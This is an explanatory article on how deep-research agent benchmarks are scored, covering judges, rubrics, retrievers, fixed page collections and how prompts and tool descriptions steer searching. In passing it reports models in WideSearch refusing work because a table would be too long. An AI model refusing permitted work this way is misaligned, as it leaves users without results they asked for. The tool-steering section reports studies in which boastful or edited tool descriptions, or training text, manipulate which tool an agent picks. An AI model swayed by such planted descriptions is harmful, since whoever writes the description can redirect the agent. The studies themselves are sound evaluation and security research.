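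Suppose a rubric has three desirable points worth 10, 10 and 5, and one fault worth −10. A report with the first and third points scores 15 out of 25, or 60%. If it also contains the fault, it scores 5 out of 25, or 20%. About one criterion in ten is negative. The largest penalty is −500, for dangerous medical recommendations, and it can cancel all the points the report earned. Penalties discourage guessing more than F1 does, but only for faults that the experts listed.

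Perplexity's product came first with 70.5%, using Claude Opus 4.6 as its model. The same model with Anthropic's search and code tools scored 59.8%, and Google's Gemini Deep Research scored 59.0%. With the older Claude Opus 4.5, Perplexity's product scored 67.2% and the model with Anthropic's tools scored 46.7%. Perplexity's setup therefore added about 11 points with Opus 4.6 and 20 with Opus 4.5, so its effect depended on the model, as in the invented planner example. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which parts of the product made the difference.

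It is hard to tell how much making the benchmark helped Perplexity. Some of the design worked against the company, because the requests were ones that had left its users unhappy, and the experts tightened rubrics on which its product did too well. But the tasks reflect what people ask Perplexity for, and the company has presumably built its product around such requests.

### Good research in the wrong format

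WideSearch gives zero to a response that its program can't read as a table or that has the wrong columns, though it allows small differences in column names. A system could find all 533 concerts, make a mistake in the table's markup and score the same as one that found nothing. Wong and colleagues had planned to test dedicated deep research products but dropped the plan because the products often returned a long report with several tables. The commercial systems in their results are ordinary assistants with web browsing.

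Some of the other zeros in WideSearch also have little to do with finding facts. Models sent badly formed tool calls, filled up their context windows, or refused because the table would be too long. A few asked the user to narrow down the question, which could be the best response to a real user, but the benchmark had nobody to reply.

An average score mixes these formatting failures with research errors. Suppose System A has an item F1 of 60% on its readable tables, but 10% of its tables are unreadable and score zero, while System B has an item F1 of 56% and always gets the format right. A's overall score is 54%, two points below B's, even though A's readable tables are better. Publishing the share of unreadable responses next to the score would reveal this. Leaving those responses out could inflate A's score, because the longest and hardest tables may be the most likely to break. A fairer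 check is to have the model reformat its existing findings, without new searches, and then score them again.

A scaffold that checks the table before submitting it, and returns it to the model if it is malformed, could prevent many of these zeros without making the model any better at research.

The penalty for poor format also varies between benchmarks. In DRACO, presentation accounts for about 14% of the criteria, so a badly laid-out report can still earn most of the points. If the grader crashes, Perplexity's WANDR records an error instead of a zero, so the crash doesn't count as a failed answer.

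### How judges work, and how they go wrong

For a short-answer question, the judge typically receives the question, the reference answer and the system's response. It should accept "White; 5,876" when the reference answer is "White; 5876", but it can reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one.

Suppose a judge accepts a share $s$ of the correct answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. A system with true accuracy $a$ will then appear to score

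$$a s + (1 - a) f.$$

With $s = 0.98$ and $f = 0.05$, a system whose true score is 90% appears to score 88.7%, and one whose true score is 30% appears to score 32.9%. The gap between them shrinks from 60 points to about 56. Their order stays the same as long as the judge is equally strict with both, but it can change if the judge is more lenient with one system, perhaps because of that system's style.

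Small scoring errors matter most for strict success, because wrongly rejecting one cell fails the whole table. If the scoring program had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly rejecting each correct cell, a perfect 940-cell table would pass only 39% of the time. Wong and colleagues compared four judge models with human graders on 200 WideSearch responses and found agreement of 97.8% to 98.3%. They had already revised tasks on which the automatic and human scores disagreed, so agreement might be lower on new tasks.

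BrowseComp has shorter answers, but its scores also depend on the judge. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, both the judge model and its prompt affect the scores, and open-source judges can introduce a systematic bias. The GLM-5 team chose OpenAI's official prompt with o3-mini as the judge, which came closest to human grading in its case studies. Anthropic used a Claude model to judge Claude Opus 5, so a one-point difference between the two developers' BrowseComp scores could come from the grading.

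DRACO shows that the effect can be large for long reports. Zhong and colleagues had three models judge the same systems with the same rubrics.

| System | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity with Opus 4.6 | 70.5% | 75.5% | 50.4% |
| Perplexity with Opus 4.5 | 67.2% | 70.3% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.8% | 70.1% | 42.7% |
| Google's research product | 59.0% | 61.4% | 37.8% |
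| OpenAI's research product, o3 | 52.1% | 49.4% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.7% | 58.7% | 31.9% |
| OpenAI's research product, o4-mini | 41.9% | 41.7% | 25.3% |

The top system's DRACO score ranges from about 50% to 76% depending on the judge, so a score means little unless the judge is named. Zhong and colleagues describe the ranking as stable, and the first four places are the same with every judge, but the order changes lower down. OpenAI's o3 product is five points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 when Gemini judges, level with it when GPT-5.2 judges, and nine points behind when Claude judges.

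Compared with the Gemini judge, the Claude judge adds 10 to 12 points to the two Claude models that ran with Anthropic's tools, but only 3 to 5 points to Perplexity's product, which also used Claude models. The larger increase may come from how the two models write when they work outside Perplexity's product, rather than from a general bias towards Claude models. Having people grade a sample of the same reports could test this.

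The main DRACO results have error margins of 0.2 to 0.4 points. These margins measure how much the score varies when one judge grades repeatedly, not how much it would vary with a different judge or different tasks. If the standard deviation across tasks were 25 points, which is a guess, the average over 100 tasks would have a standard error of 2.5 points.

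## The search engine and the document collection

The search engine affects a score from the first query, whereas the judge affects it only after the run has ended. A model can only read pages that the engine returns. Each search service has its own index of pages and its own retriever, the component that turns a query into a ranked list of documents, and commercial providers do not disclose the details of either. If Service A ranks the page about WorkTime's developer third and Service B ranks it fortieth, a model that receives ten results per query will find the page easily with Service A and may never find it with Service B. Two models that use different services are therefore taking different tests, even if the questions are identical.

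The test also changes over time. One task in *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) is to find how many accounts of grandmasters and international masters chess.com reported closing in 2024. No page gave the total when the task was written, so a model had to derive it from other published figures. If someone posts the total, the task becomes a lookup. New information can also make a reference answer wrong, and a deleted page can make a question unanswerable. A model tested in December may score higher than one tested in June only because the web changed in between.

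One remedy is to store a set of pages and test every model on the stored copy. BrowseComp-Plus does this for BrowseComp's questions.

### Building BrowseComp-Plus

BrowseComp supplies questions and answers but no pages, so BrowseComp-Plus had to collect the evidence. It gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and told it to search for pages that support every clue. One question asks for a publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three authors, including one who was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another who holds a PhD. The answer is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making*, and the evidence consists of its abstract, a staff page from an institute in West Bengal and the profile of a researcher with a doctorate from Dublin.

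According to *BrowseComp-Plus*, o3 returned no usable evidence for 124 of the 1,266 questions. For another 137, at least one of the pages failed to download, in some cases because o3 had made up the address. That left 1,005 questions for people to check.

Fourteen university students spent more than 400 hours checking the questions and their supporting pages. For each clue, they marked the passage that supports it, then decided whether the pages together were enough to answer the question. If not, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. They also marked which pages contain the answer, even if only implicitly, as when a question asks how many papers someone wrote and the page lists seven. Of the original questions, 830 (66%) passed.

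A collection of only useful pages would be too easy to search, so the team added distractors. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, and the team searched Google for each of these and saved up to 100 results. After removing duplicates, they had 100,195 documents, with an average of six evidence documents and 76 distractors per question. Some distractors probably do little to make the search harder. One of the simpler questions in the bread example was "What research publications were published before June 2023?", and the pages collected for that example include an infographic about design in American businesses.

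In the main tests, a model can only search. Each query returns the first 512 tokens of five documents, although the average document has about 5,200 words. For 86.5% of the questions, the answer appears in the first 512 tokens of at least one document marked as containing it. For the rest, the model has to infer the answer from other text or already know it.

### The same models with two retrievers

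When the documents are fixed, researchers can change only the retriever. BM25, a standard method from the 1990s, scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. It should find the West Bengal staff page easily, because the page contains "Assistant Professor" and "West Bengal". The bread paper is harder to find, since the opening of its abstract shares little more than the word "traditions" with the question. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network with 8 billion parameters, instead converts queries and documents into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. It then ranks the documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. It can match "culinary innovations" to a text about bread even if the two share no words.

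These are the 2025 results from *BrowseComp-Plus*, with GPT-5, o3 and gpt-oss-120B on high reasoning effort. The last column gives the average number of searches per question, with the BM25 figure first.

| Model | No search | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.2% | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 / 21.7 |
| o3 | 19.5% | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 / 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 3.1% | 28.7% | 42.9% | 19.5 / 18.4 |
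| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7% | 14.3% | 36.8% | 10.0 / 9.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.4% | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11.2 / 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10.4 / 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 15.5% | 33.0% | 10.6 / 9.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 19.0% | 28.7% | 7.4 / 6.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 / 0.9 |
| SearchR1-32B | 0.5% | 3.9% | 10.4% | 1.8 / 1.7 |

Every model scored higher with the better retriever, and nearly all searched less. GPT-5 gained 14 points, and its total bill for the 830 questions fell from $400 to $361. GPT-4.1 and the two Claude models more than doubled their scores.

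The retriever also interacts with the model, so changing it can change the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Sonnet 4 by about five points with BM25 and trails it by about eight with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. With 830 questions, neither gap is likely to be chance. Comparing models tested with different retrievers could also mislead. The open model gpt-oss-120B beats Opus 4 with either retriever, but Opus 4 would appear to lead by 36.1% to 28.7% if it were tested with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and gpt-oss-120B with BM25.

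The scores without search show how much of each result could come from memory. GPT-5 answered 26% of the questions without search and o3 answered 20%. No other model reached 8%, so those two may have seen BrowseComp questions in training. The selection of questions might also contribute, since the benchmark kept only questions that o3 had been able to document.

GPT-5 scored 59.9% when it used Google's search instead, between its scores with the two retrievers. Google had to pick its results from the whole web, so GPT-5 scoring lower with it than with Qwen3-Embedding-8B doesn't show that Google is a worse retriever.

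### Finding the evidence and using it

GPT-4.1 went through the largest variety of search setups, which together give a rough idea of where it loses points.

| What GPT-4.1 had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No documents | 3.9% |
| BM25 | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 35.4% |
| The same, plus a tool that opens whole documents | 43.6% |
| The same retriever, plus a second model that reorders its top 20 results | 47.1% |
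| All the evidence documents, with no searching | 93.5% |

GPT-4.1 answers 93.5% of the questions when it is given the right pages, and people confirmed that the documents for the other 6.5% also contain enough to work out the answer. The retriever accounts for only part of the 46-point gap between the last two rows, because in the last row GPT-4.1 also didn't have to think of queries or recognize promising results, both of which depend on the model's skill.

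A model that writes good queries can make up for much of a retriever's weakness, though not all of it. When the team gave BM25 a whole question as its query, the top 100 results contained only 4.7% of the evidence documents. GPT-5's own queries, about 23 per question with five results each, returned roughly 116 results containing 61.7% of them. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B as the retriever, the whole question found 47.7% and GPT-5's queries found 79.0%.

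### Scores since 2025

The retrieval project Tevatron hosts the benchmark's leaderboard data, which has entries up to February 2026. On the leaderboard, GPT-5 scores 57.6% with BM25, 71.7% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 74.1% with a commercial retriever from Mixedbread. The first two scores differ slightly from the results above because the leaderboard uses a different judge.

In March 2026 the French company LightOn reported 87.6% for GPT-5 with its own retriever, Reason-ModernColBERT. LightOn's *The Bloated Retriever Era Is Over* (2026) puts its size at 149 million parameters, about a fifty-fourth of Qwen3-Embedding-8B. It uses a method called late interaction, which keeps a separate vector for every token instead of one for the whole text. With $\mathbf{h}_i$ for the query's token vectors and $\mathbf{v}_j$ for the document's, the score is

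$$s(q,d) = \sum_i \max_j \mathbf{h}_i^\top \mathbf{v}_j.$$

A multi-vector retriever matches each query token to the closest document token, so one relevant sentence can raise the rank of a long document that is mostly about something else. Representing the document as a single vector may lose that sentence, because the vector averages over the whole text.

According to LightOn, gpt-oss-120B with a later version of this retriever reached the score that GPT-5 first got with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. In the original tests, gpt-oss-120B and GPT-5 were 27 points apart. But the retriever shouldn't be credited with all of this. Tevatron's leaderboard has two BM25 entries for gpt-oss-120B on high effort, one from August 2025 at 29.2% and one from December at 43.6%. The model and the retriever have the same names in both, but the average number of searches rose from 19 to 47. Something else in the setup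 must have changed, and the leaderboard's scaffold column is empty.

Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) report the highest recent scores on BrowseComp-Plus in *CORE*. They ran GPT-5.4 in three scaffolds that all searched the same index, and it scored 84.7%, 91.5% and 94.9%. The top score is slightly higher than GPT-4.1's when given all the evidence, so the benchmark has little room left to separate the strongest systems.

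In a separate test with a smaller model trained for research, Vuong and colleagues looked at what each search result contains. Ranking passages by their vectors gave 62.6%. Adding a late-interaction model, which reordered the passages and cut each to its most relevant snippet, raised this to 70.8%. A retriever can therefore help by choosing which part of a page to show, as well as which page.

### What the fixed collection leaves out

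BrowseComp-Plus dropped 436 of BrowseComp's questions, about a third, and these are unlikely to be a random sample. Removing the faulty ones, such as 13 with ambiguous answers, does no harm. But 42 others needed distances from Google Maps, which a fixed set of documents can't supply. Questions that rely on blocked sites or interactive pages were also more likely to fail the download step, and these often demand the most browsing skill. *BrowseComp-Plus* acknowledges that starting from o3's searches may have biased the collection towards pages that o3 finds easily. This could favour OpenAI's models, although the annotators replaced many of the pages.

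A person who finds WorkTime's website can click through to the company behind it, but a model in BrowseComp-Plus has to send another query because it has no tool for following links. The collection leaves out multimedia and any PDF that the team's software could not read. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle pages with menus, forms or charts.

The document collection's size may be its most serious limitation. The benchmark's creators tested the effect of size by adding pages from a large educational web collection, bringing the total to about 9.8 million documents.

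| | Original collection | With the added pages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, BM25 | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| SearchR1-32B, BM25 | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| SearchR1-32B, Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 10.4% | 8.3% |

The better retriever still wins in the larger collection, but its advantage shrinks from 6.9 points to 1.7 for Qwen3-32B and from 6.5 to 3.6 for SearchR1-32B. *BrowseComp-Plus* concludes from the unchanged order that the original size is adequate. BM25 probably improved because a larger collection gives it a better estimate of which words are rare, while the vector-based retriever had millions of new documents to confuse with the right ones. Qwen3-32B and SearchR1-32B are the two weakest models in the study and search only once or twice per question, so it is unclear whether GPT-5's 14-point gain would hold in a larger collection.

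In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) later moved some of the BrowseComp-Plus questions to ClimbMix, a far larger collection that was not built around them. NVIDIA assembled its 553 million documents to train language models. AI agents split each question into separate facts, looked for a ClimbMix document to support each one, and searched for rival answers. A person then reviewed the results. The release includes only 80 of these questions, and the team edited 43 of them, mostly by rewording or narrowing them.

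Questions seem to get harder in the larger collection. On an earlier release with 57 questions, the three scaffolds that Vuong and colleagues tested with GPT-5.4 scored 50.9%, 56.1% and 68.4%, compared with 84.7% to 94.9% on BrowseComp-Plus. The gap between the best and worst scaffold also grew from 10 points to 17.5. But with so few questions, each score has a margin of error of about 12 points, and the 57 may not be typical of the full 830.

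GPT-6.1 Sol, a stronger model, scored 85.0% on the newer set of 80 with only BM25, and 52.5% without search. Across the four question sets in CMASS, it got 34 questions wrong when it searched. When Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues gave it the supporting documents directly, it answered 32 of the 34, so for this model, too, the main difficulty was finding the evidence.

### Replaying stored pages

Deep Research Bench preserves more of what a live search is like. For each task, a crawler searched widely around the subject and saved thousands of pages, typically from about 10,000 for checking a claim to 110,000 for gathering evidence. The tasks include finding a reliable figure, tracing a claim to its original source and compiling a dataset. FutureSearch, which made the benchmark and sells AI research, based about 40% of the original 89 tasks on work for clients.

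During a test, the model searches with RetroSearch, a tool that imitates Google. According to Bosse and colleagues, RetroSearch first sends the model's query to the real Google, then deletes every result that has no stored copy in RetroSearch's own database or a public web archive. A language model writes a new excerpt for each remaining page from the stored text, and RetroSearch returns the list in Google's format.

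The team ran eleven models in a ReAct loop, both on the live web and with RetroSearch. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Live web | Stored pages |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, not thinking | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, not thinking | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 0.40 | 0.36 |
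| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Mistral Small | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Nine of the eleven models did worse with stored pages than on the live web, and the average score fell from 0.39 to 0.35. The ranking changed little, with a rank correlation of about 0.93, so stored pages are good enough to tell strong models from weak ones but less reliable for close comparisons. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by three points on the live web and trails it by seven with stored pages. Some of that difference is probably noise, since there were only 89 tasks and two runs of each.

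Every model will tend to fail a task if the crawler missed a page with the answer, but the task becomes easier if the crawler missed a misleading page. Bosse and colleagues think misleading pages are harder to capture, because the route to the right answer is easier to predict than the many routes to wrong ones. Models using RetroSearch also don't encounter the blocked and broken pages of the real web, which should raise their scores. Scores fell anyway, so missing evidence may have had a larger effect, although the rewritten excerpts could also have contributed.

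RetroSearch freezes the stored pages, but Google still chooses and orders the results on the day of the test. As newer pages push older ones down Google's list, RetroSearch will probably have to delete more of each list and return fewer results. A model trained after the pages were saved may also already know things that an earlier model had to look up, so the team expects to make new snapshots from time to time. BrowseComp-Plus avoids changing rankings by running its own retriever, but it has the same problem with newer models.

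Deep Research Bench has since grown to 169 tasks. On FutureSearch's June 2026 leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6 on high effort ranks first with 0.553, while the newer Opus 4.8 on the same setting has 0.502. Opus 4.8 may be worse at these tasks, but a stored collection could also lower a model's score if the model looks for pages that the crawler didn't collect, a risk that Bosse and colleagues raised in 2025.

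Finished products such as ChatGPT come with their own search and can't be connected to RetroSearch, so Bosse and colleagues could test them only on the live web. They had to leave out 23 of the 89 tasks because those tasks require blocking a page that gives the answer away.

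## How instructions and tool descriptions steer a model's searching

A fixed document collection gives every model the same pages to find, but each model still has to decide when to search, which tool to use and when to stop. The scaffold influences those decisions. This influence, tool steering, has four channels:

- the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the question
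- the names and descriptions of the tools
- the form of the tools, such as whether a search returns excerpts or full pages
- tool calls that the scaffold forces, or makes itself before the model starts

### The system prompt

A system prompt can cover when to search, how to word a query and when to stop. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, on questions from BrowseComp-Plus. It scored about 8% with the benchmark's default prompt and 47.8% with their own prompt. By comparison, GPT-5 gained 14 points from a better retriever.

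*BrowseComp-Plus* describes the default prompt as OpenAI's original BrowseComp prompt with added instructions to use the search tool and cite sources. The prompt from Sun and colleagues is far more detailed. The model must list every condition in the question, turn the list into a checklist, and open any promising search result, because excerpts are not enough. It should make at least 5 tool calls for a simple question and up to 50 for a complex one. If the evidence for any checklist item is weak, it must search again.

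Because these instructions stay in the context, the model still has a rule against stopping early after a search fails. Some models seem to need such a rule. Qwen3-32B averaged less than one search per question, even though the default prompt told it to use the search tool. It could evidently use the evidence once it had it, because it answered 83% of the questions when *BrowseComp-Plus* supplied all the evidence documents.

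Sun and colleagues mention the 40-point difference only in passing, in an appendix. They don't break it down by instruction or confirm that the tools and context limit were the same in both runs. Their test set had 150 questions, so chance can't explain a gap of this size, but it is unclear which part of the prompt mattered.

### Tool names and descriptions

A model has to choose a tool based on its name, description and list of inputs, because it can't inspect the tool's code. Anthropic's *define tools*, a guide for developers, recommends stating what the tool does, when to use it, what it returns and what its inputs mean.

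Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, tested how much a tool's description alone can shift a model's choice of tool. They took 258 requests that each needed one function, and gave the model two copies of that function. One copy kept its original description, and the other had an added sentence saying it was the most effective function for the purpose and should be used whenever possible. They ran each request twice, swapping the order of the copies. GPT-4.1 correctly used the edited copy in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of more than seven to one. Combining several such edits raised the ratio to twelve to one.

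The order of tool descriptions also affects which tool a model uses. When both descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first copy in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. The small model Qwen2.5-7B never correctly used the second.

Different models also respond to different cues. The sentence "This function is maintained" gave the edited copy a lead of nearly five to one with GPT-4.1 but made almost no difference with Qwen2.5-7B.

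Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, used real tools instead of copies. They collected ten groups of five interchangeable services, such as weather forecasts, and sent 100 requests to each group. To cancel out the effect of order, they rotated the list so that every service came first once per request. If $P_i$ is the share of requests for which a model picks service $i$, its bias within a group is

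$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{5}\right|.$$

A model that picks one service 60% of the time and the other four 10% each has a bias of 0.4, meaning 40% of its choices would have to change for an even split. The seven models in the main comparison had average biases between 0.25 and 0.37.

Blankenstein and colleagues then altered the services' names and descriptions. Scrambling the description of the service Gemini 2.5 Flash chose most often in each group shifted about 42% of the model's choices. Swapping the descriptions of its most and least chosen services shifted 34%. Changing only the names had a smaller and less consistent effect.

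Neither experiment involved web research, and the tools were interchangeable, so picking one over another did little harm. GPT-4.1 made a correct call in 79% of cases with the boastful sentence and 81% without it. In a web research task, the tools usually do different jobs, so a model that keeps searching because the search tool has the more appealing description may never open the page with the answer.

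A description can also change how a model words its queries. When Anthropic launched Claude's web search tool, it noticed that the model was needlessly adding "2025" to queries, which skewed the results. *Writing effective tools for agents* reports that Anthropic fixed this by improving the tool description, but gives no figures. For the astronaut question, an unneeded "2025" could push old NASA biographies down the list of results. A tester who rewrote the tool's description could unknowingly reintroduce the problem.

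### Better documentation on BrowseComp questions

Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, varied tool documentation on questions from BrowseComp-Plus. They divided its documents by subject and assigned each part to one of nine search tools. The tools had names such as "search_1" and almost no description, so a model had to try them to find out which one covered, say, academic papers. A second version added a tenth tool that searched all the documents.

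Their method, ToolObserver, writes the missing descriptions automatically. A model first attempts 83 training questions with the bare tools. An editor model reads the trajectories and correct answers in batches of ten and drafts a description of each tool. It then merges the drafts and keeps the patterns that several batches support. The process repeats up to three times. Hallinan and colleagues compared the result with accurate documentation and with EasyTool, an earlier method that rewrites descriptions without trying the tools. The scores are for the 747 remaining questions.

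| | Almost no description | EasyTool | ToolObserver | Accurate documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, nine tools | 18.1% | 18.9% | 21.9% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, nine tools | 3.1% | 7.1% | 3.2% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5, ten tools | 21.8% | 17.1% | 22.1% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, ten tools | 9.7% | 8.2% | 12.8% | 12.6% |

Accurate documentation helped in every row. With nine tools, it also reduced GPT-5's average number of calls from 10 to 7, presumably because the model no longer had to try out the tools. GPT-5's lead over GPT-5-mini narrowed with the documentation from 15 points to 13 when there were nine tools, but widened from 12 to 15 when there were ten.

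The automatic rewrites were less reliable. ToolObserver helped only GPT-5 with nine tools and only GPT-5-mini with ten. EasyTool more than doubled GPT-5-mini's score in one setting and lowered GPT-5's by almost five points in another. Hallinan and colleagues attribute EasyTool's success to a lucky rewrite. Differences of less than about four points between the GPT-5 scores could also be due to chance.

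It is not entirely clear what these percentages measure, because the paper defines accuracy in one place as agreement with an ideal sequence of tool calls and in another as the correctness of the answer. Under the first definition, the gains would show better tool choice but not necessarily better answers. The scores are far below the 70% that GPT-5 reached in the original BrowseComp-Plus tests, which used a much larger retriever and a higher reasoning effort.

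Missing documentation can also make a model fail completely. In a separate test with simple functions, Hallinan and colleagues kept the descriptions but removed the names of the inputs. GPT-5 scored zero because it kept calling the functions without inputs. ToolObserver's descriptions raised its success rate to 86%, compared with 95% with the full documentation.

### Excerpts, full pages and native search

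A tool's design determines what a call returns. Adding a tool for opening whole documents raised GPT-4.1's score on BrowseComp-Plus by eight points, but raised Qwen3-32B's by only 1.3. Qwen3-32B, the weaker model, rarely used the tool, opening 0.27 documents per question compared with GPT-4.1's 1.85.

Page-opening tools also differ. The one in *BrowseComp-Plus* returns the whole document, while Sun and colleagues' tool cuts it off after 4,096 tokens. In *LiveBrowseComp*, the model's call must specify what to look for, and the tool returns a summary written for that purpose. If the call specifies the wrong thing, the summary may omit a fact that the model would have found on the full page.

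Testers must also choose between a custom search function and the native search tool that the developer supplies with the model. Native tools can do more than search. According to Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering*, its newer search tools have Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 filter results with code by default, so less irrelevant text enters the context. They lose this filtering when a tester connects them to a plain custom function. Giving every model its own native search avoids that loss, but then the search tools also differ in index, ranking and filtering.

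### Forced and pre-set calls

A scaffold can also remove the model's choice of whether to search, either by requiring a tool call at a given step or by running a search itself and adding the results to the context. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used the second approach, giving Claude retrieved material before each response. Anthropic later gave Claude a search tool so that it could find the material itself.

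A pre-set search tests whether a model can use the results it receives, but not whether it would have known to search or what to search for. With a forced call, the model still has to write the query. Forcing a call would help a model like Qwen3-32B get started, though most BrowseComp questions need many more searches after that.

Extra searches can also do harm. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search generally improved accuracy on answerable questions but made models less likely to decline unanswerable ones. Reasoning models and deep research systems were especially prone to needless searching. The models chose to make these searches, but forced searches could well have the same effect. BrowseComp can't measure this harm because all its questions are supposed to have an answer.

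A scaffold can also force an answer. In *LiveBrowseComp*, once a model reaches 250 steps or fills its context, the scaffold instructs it to answer from what it has found so far. This can raise the score but not lower it, because a wrong answer is penalized no more than a missing one.

### Prompts and tools that suit one model

Developers usually tune a prompt by running one model, reading its failures and adding an instruction for each, so the instructions correct that model's habits. The instruction "Do not terminate prematurely" helps a model that gives up after one search, but it could make a model that already searches too much waste its budget.

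Models also differ in how closely they follow the same instruction. Under Sun and colleagues' detailed prompt, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.6 tool calls per question and GPT-5 averaged 14.2. GPT-5 scored 79.3%, against 70.1% in the original BrowseComp-Plus tests. Its lead over Seed-OSS-36B was therefore about 62 points with the default prompt and 32 with the detailed one. This comparison is loose because the two studies used different questions and tools, but the prompt may account for much of the lead.

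Training can have a similar effect. SearchR1-32B was trained to search with one prompt and output format, so *BrowseComp-Plus* used that prompt for it and gave every other model the shared one. That format has no place for a confidence level, so *BrowseComp-Plus* couldn't calculate the model's calibration error.

Training a model on text about a tool can make the model choose it more often. Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens filled with descriptions of one language-detection service. When choosing among five equivalent services, the model then picked that one 12.8% of the time, up from 0.6%. An even split would be 20%, so familiarity was not the only influence.

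Practice with a tool can matter more. Sun and colleagues gave Seed-OSS-36B two unusual tools, one to start a subtask in a separate context and one to return from it with a summary. Before training, the model scored 42.0% with these tools and 47.8% in a plain ReAct loop. After the same type of reinforcement learning in each setup, it scored 56.7% and 54.0%. The differences between setups are small for a test of 150 questions, but training added about 15 points with the unusual tools and about 6 in the plain loop.

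Two models given identical tools may not be equally prepared to use them. If one model was trained on a function called "search" with an input called "query", and another was trained on a different name and format, a tester who adopts the first format gives the first model an advantage. Anthropic reports that models tend to do better with formats that resemble their training data, and that the best way to name tools varies by model.

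One solution is to give each model the instructions its developer recommends. *LiveBrowseComp* reports doing this, although its appendix lists a default prompt for most of the models and a separate one for Kimi. Some models also had access to Google Scholar or Google Maps. The scores are more comparable than the developers' own figures, but the models did not all have the same instructions and tools, even though they shared a scaffold.

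### The case for plain instructions

Some would say that tuning prompts for each model defeats the purpose of the test, because few people who ask a research question add a checklist and a minimum number of searches. A model that opens the right page unprompted is more useful to them than one that has to be told, and detailed instructions hide that difference. With the same prompt, GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question and Qwen3-32B made one. On this view, Qwen3-32B's limited searching is a real weakness and its low score is deserved.

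This argument is strong when users will write their own short requests. It is weaker for a company that plans to build Seed-OSS-36B into a product, which can write one detailed prompt and use it for every customer. For that company, 47.8% is the more informative score. The gap between the two scores is also useful because it shows how much instruction the model needs.

Even a plain prompt can favor some models. BrowseComp-Plus adapted its prompt from one OpenAI wrote, and OpenAI's models may be more used to that style. A model's choice of tool also doesn't always reflect its skill. When two functions are identical and only one is described as the best, the model has no evidence against that description. Working out what nine unlabelled search tools do is useful, because many real tools are badly documented, but it is a different skill from finding WorkTime.

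### One question under two prompts

The WorkTime question shows how instructions can change which skill a question tests. The first prompt here comes from *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), and the second is the prompt that raised Seed-OSS-36B's score.

| | *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Existing knowledge | Don't use it; rely only on retrieved documents | Use it to think of search terms |
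| Searching | Many turns, with one search in each | At least 5 tool calls, up to 50 |
| When to stop | After gathering comprehensive evidence from several perspectives | After confirming every condition |

Suppose a model vaguely remembers a time-tracking program called WorkTime. With the second prompt, it can search for that name immediately, find NesterSoft and Canada on the developer's website, and check the remaining clues, so the question mostly tests memory and careful checking. With the first prompt, a model that takes the ban on using existing knowledge literally has to find the name from the clues, so the question mainly tests whether it can write queries and recognize a useful result.

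But the ban is ambiguous, because it clearly applies to the answer but may not apply to the queries. One model might ignore its guess, while another searches for WorkTime and cites the page it finds. Both would arguably have followed the instructions, and the second would probably finish sooner.

The rules for stopping cause different problems. The first prompt asks for evidence from several perspectives, which a product name doesn't need, so a model that follows it literally could keep searching long after it has found the answer. The second prompt lets the model stop once it has confirmed every clue, but if the model can't determine which eclipse the question means, it has to continue. That prompt forbids giving up, yet the description of the tool for submitting an answer allows the model to finish when it "cannot progress further", so a model that gets stuck has to choose which instruction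 to follow.

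## Search budgets, repeated attempts and teams of agents

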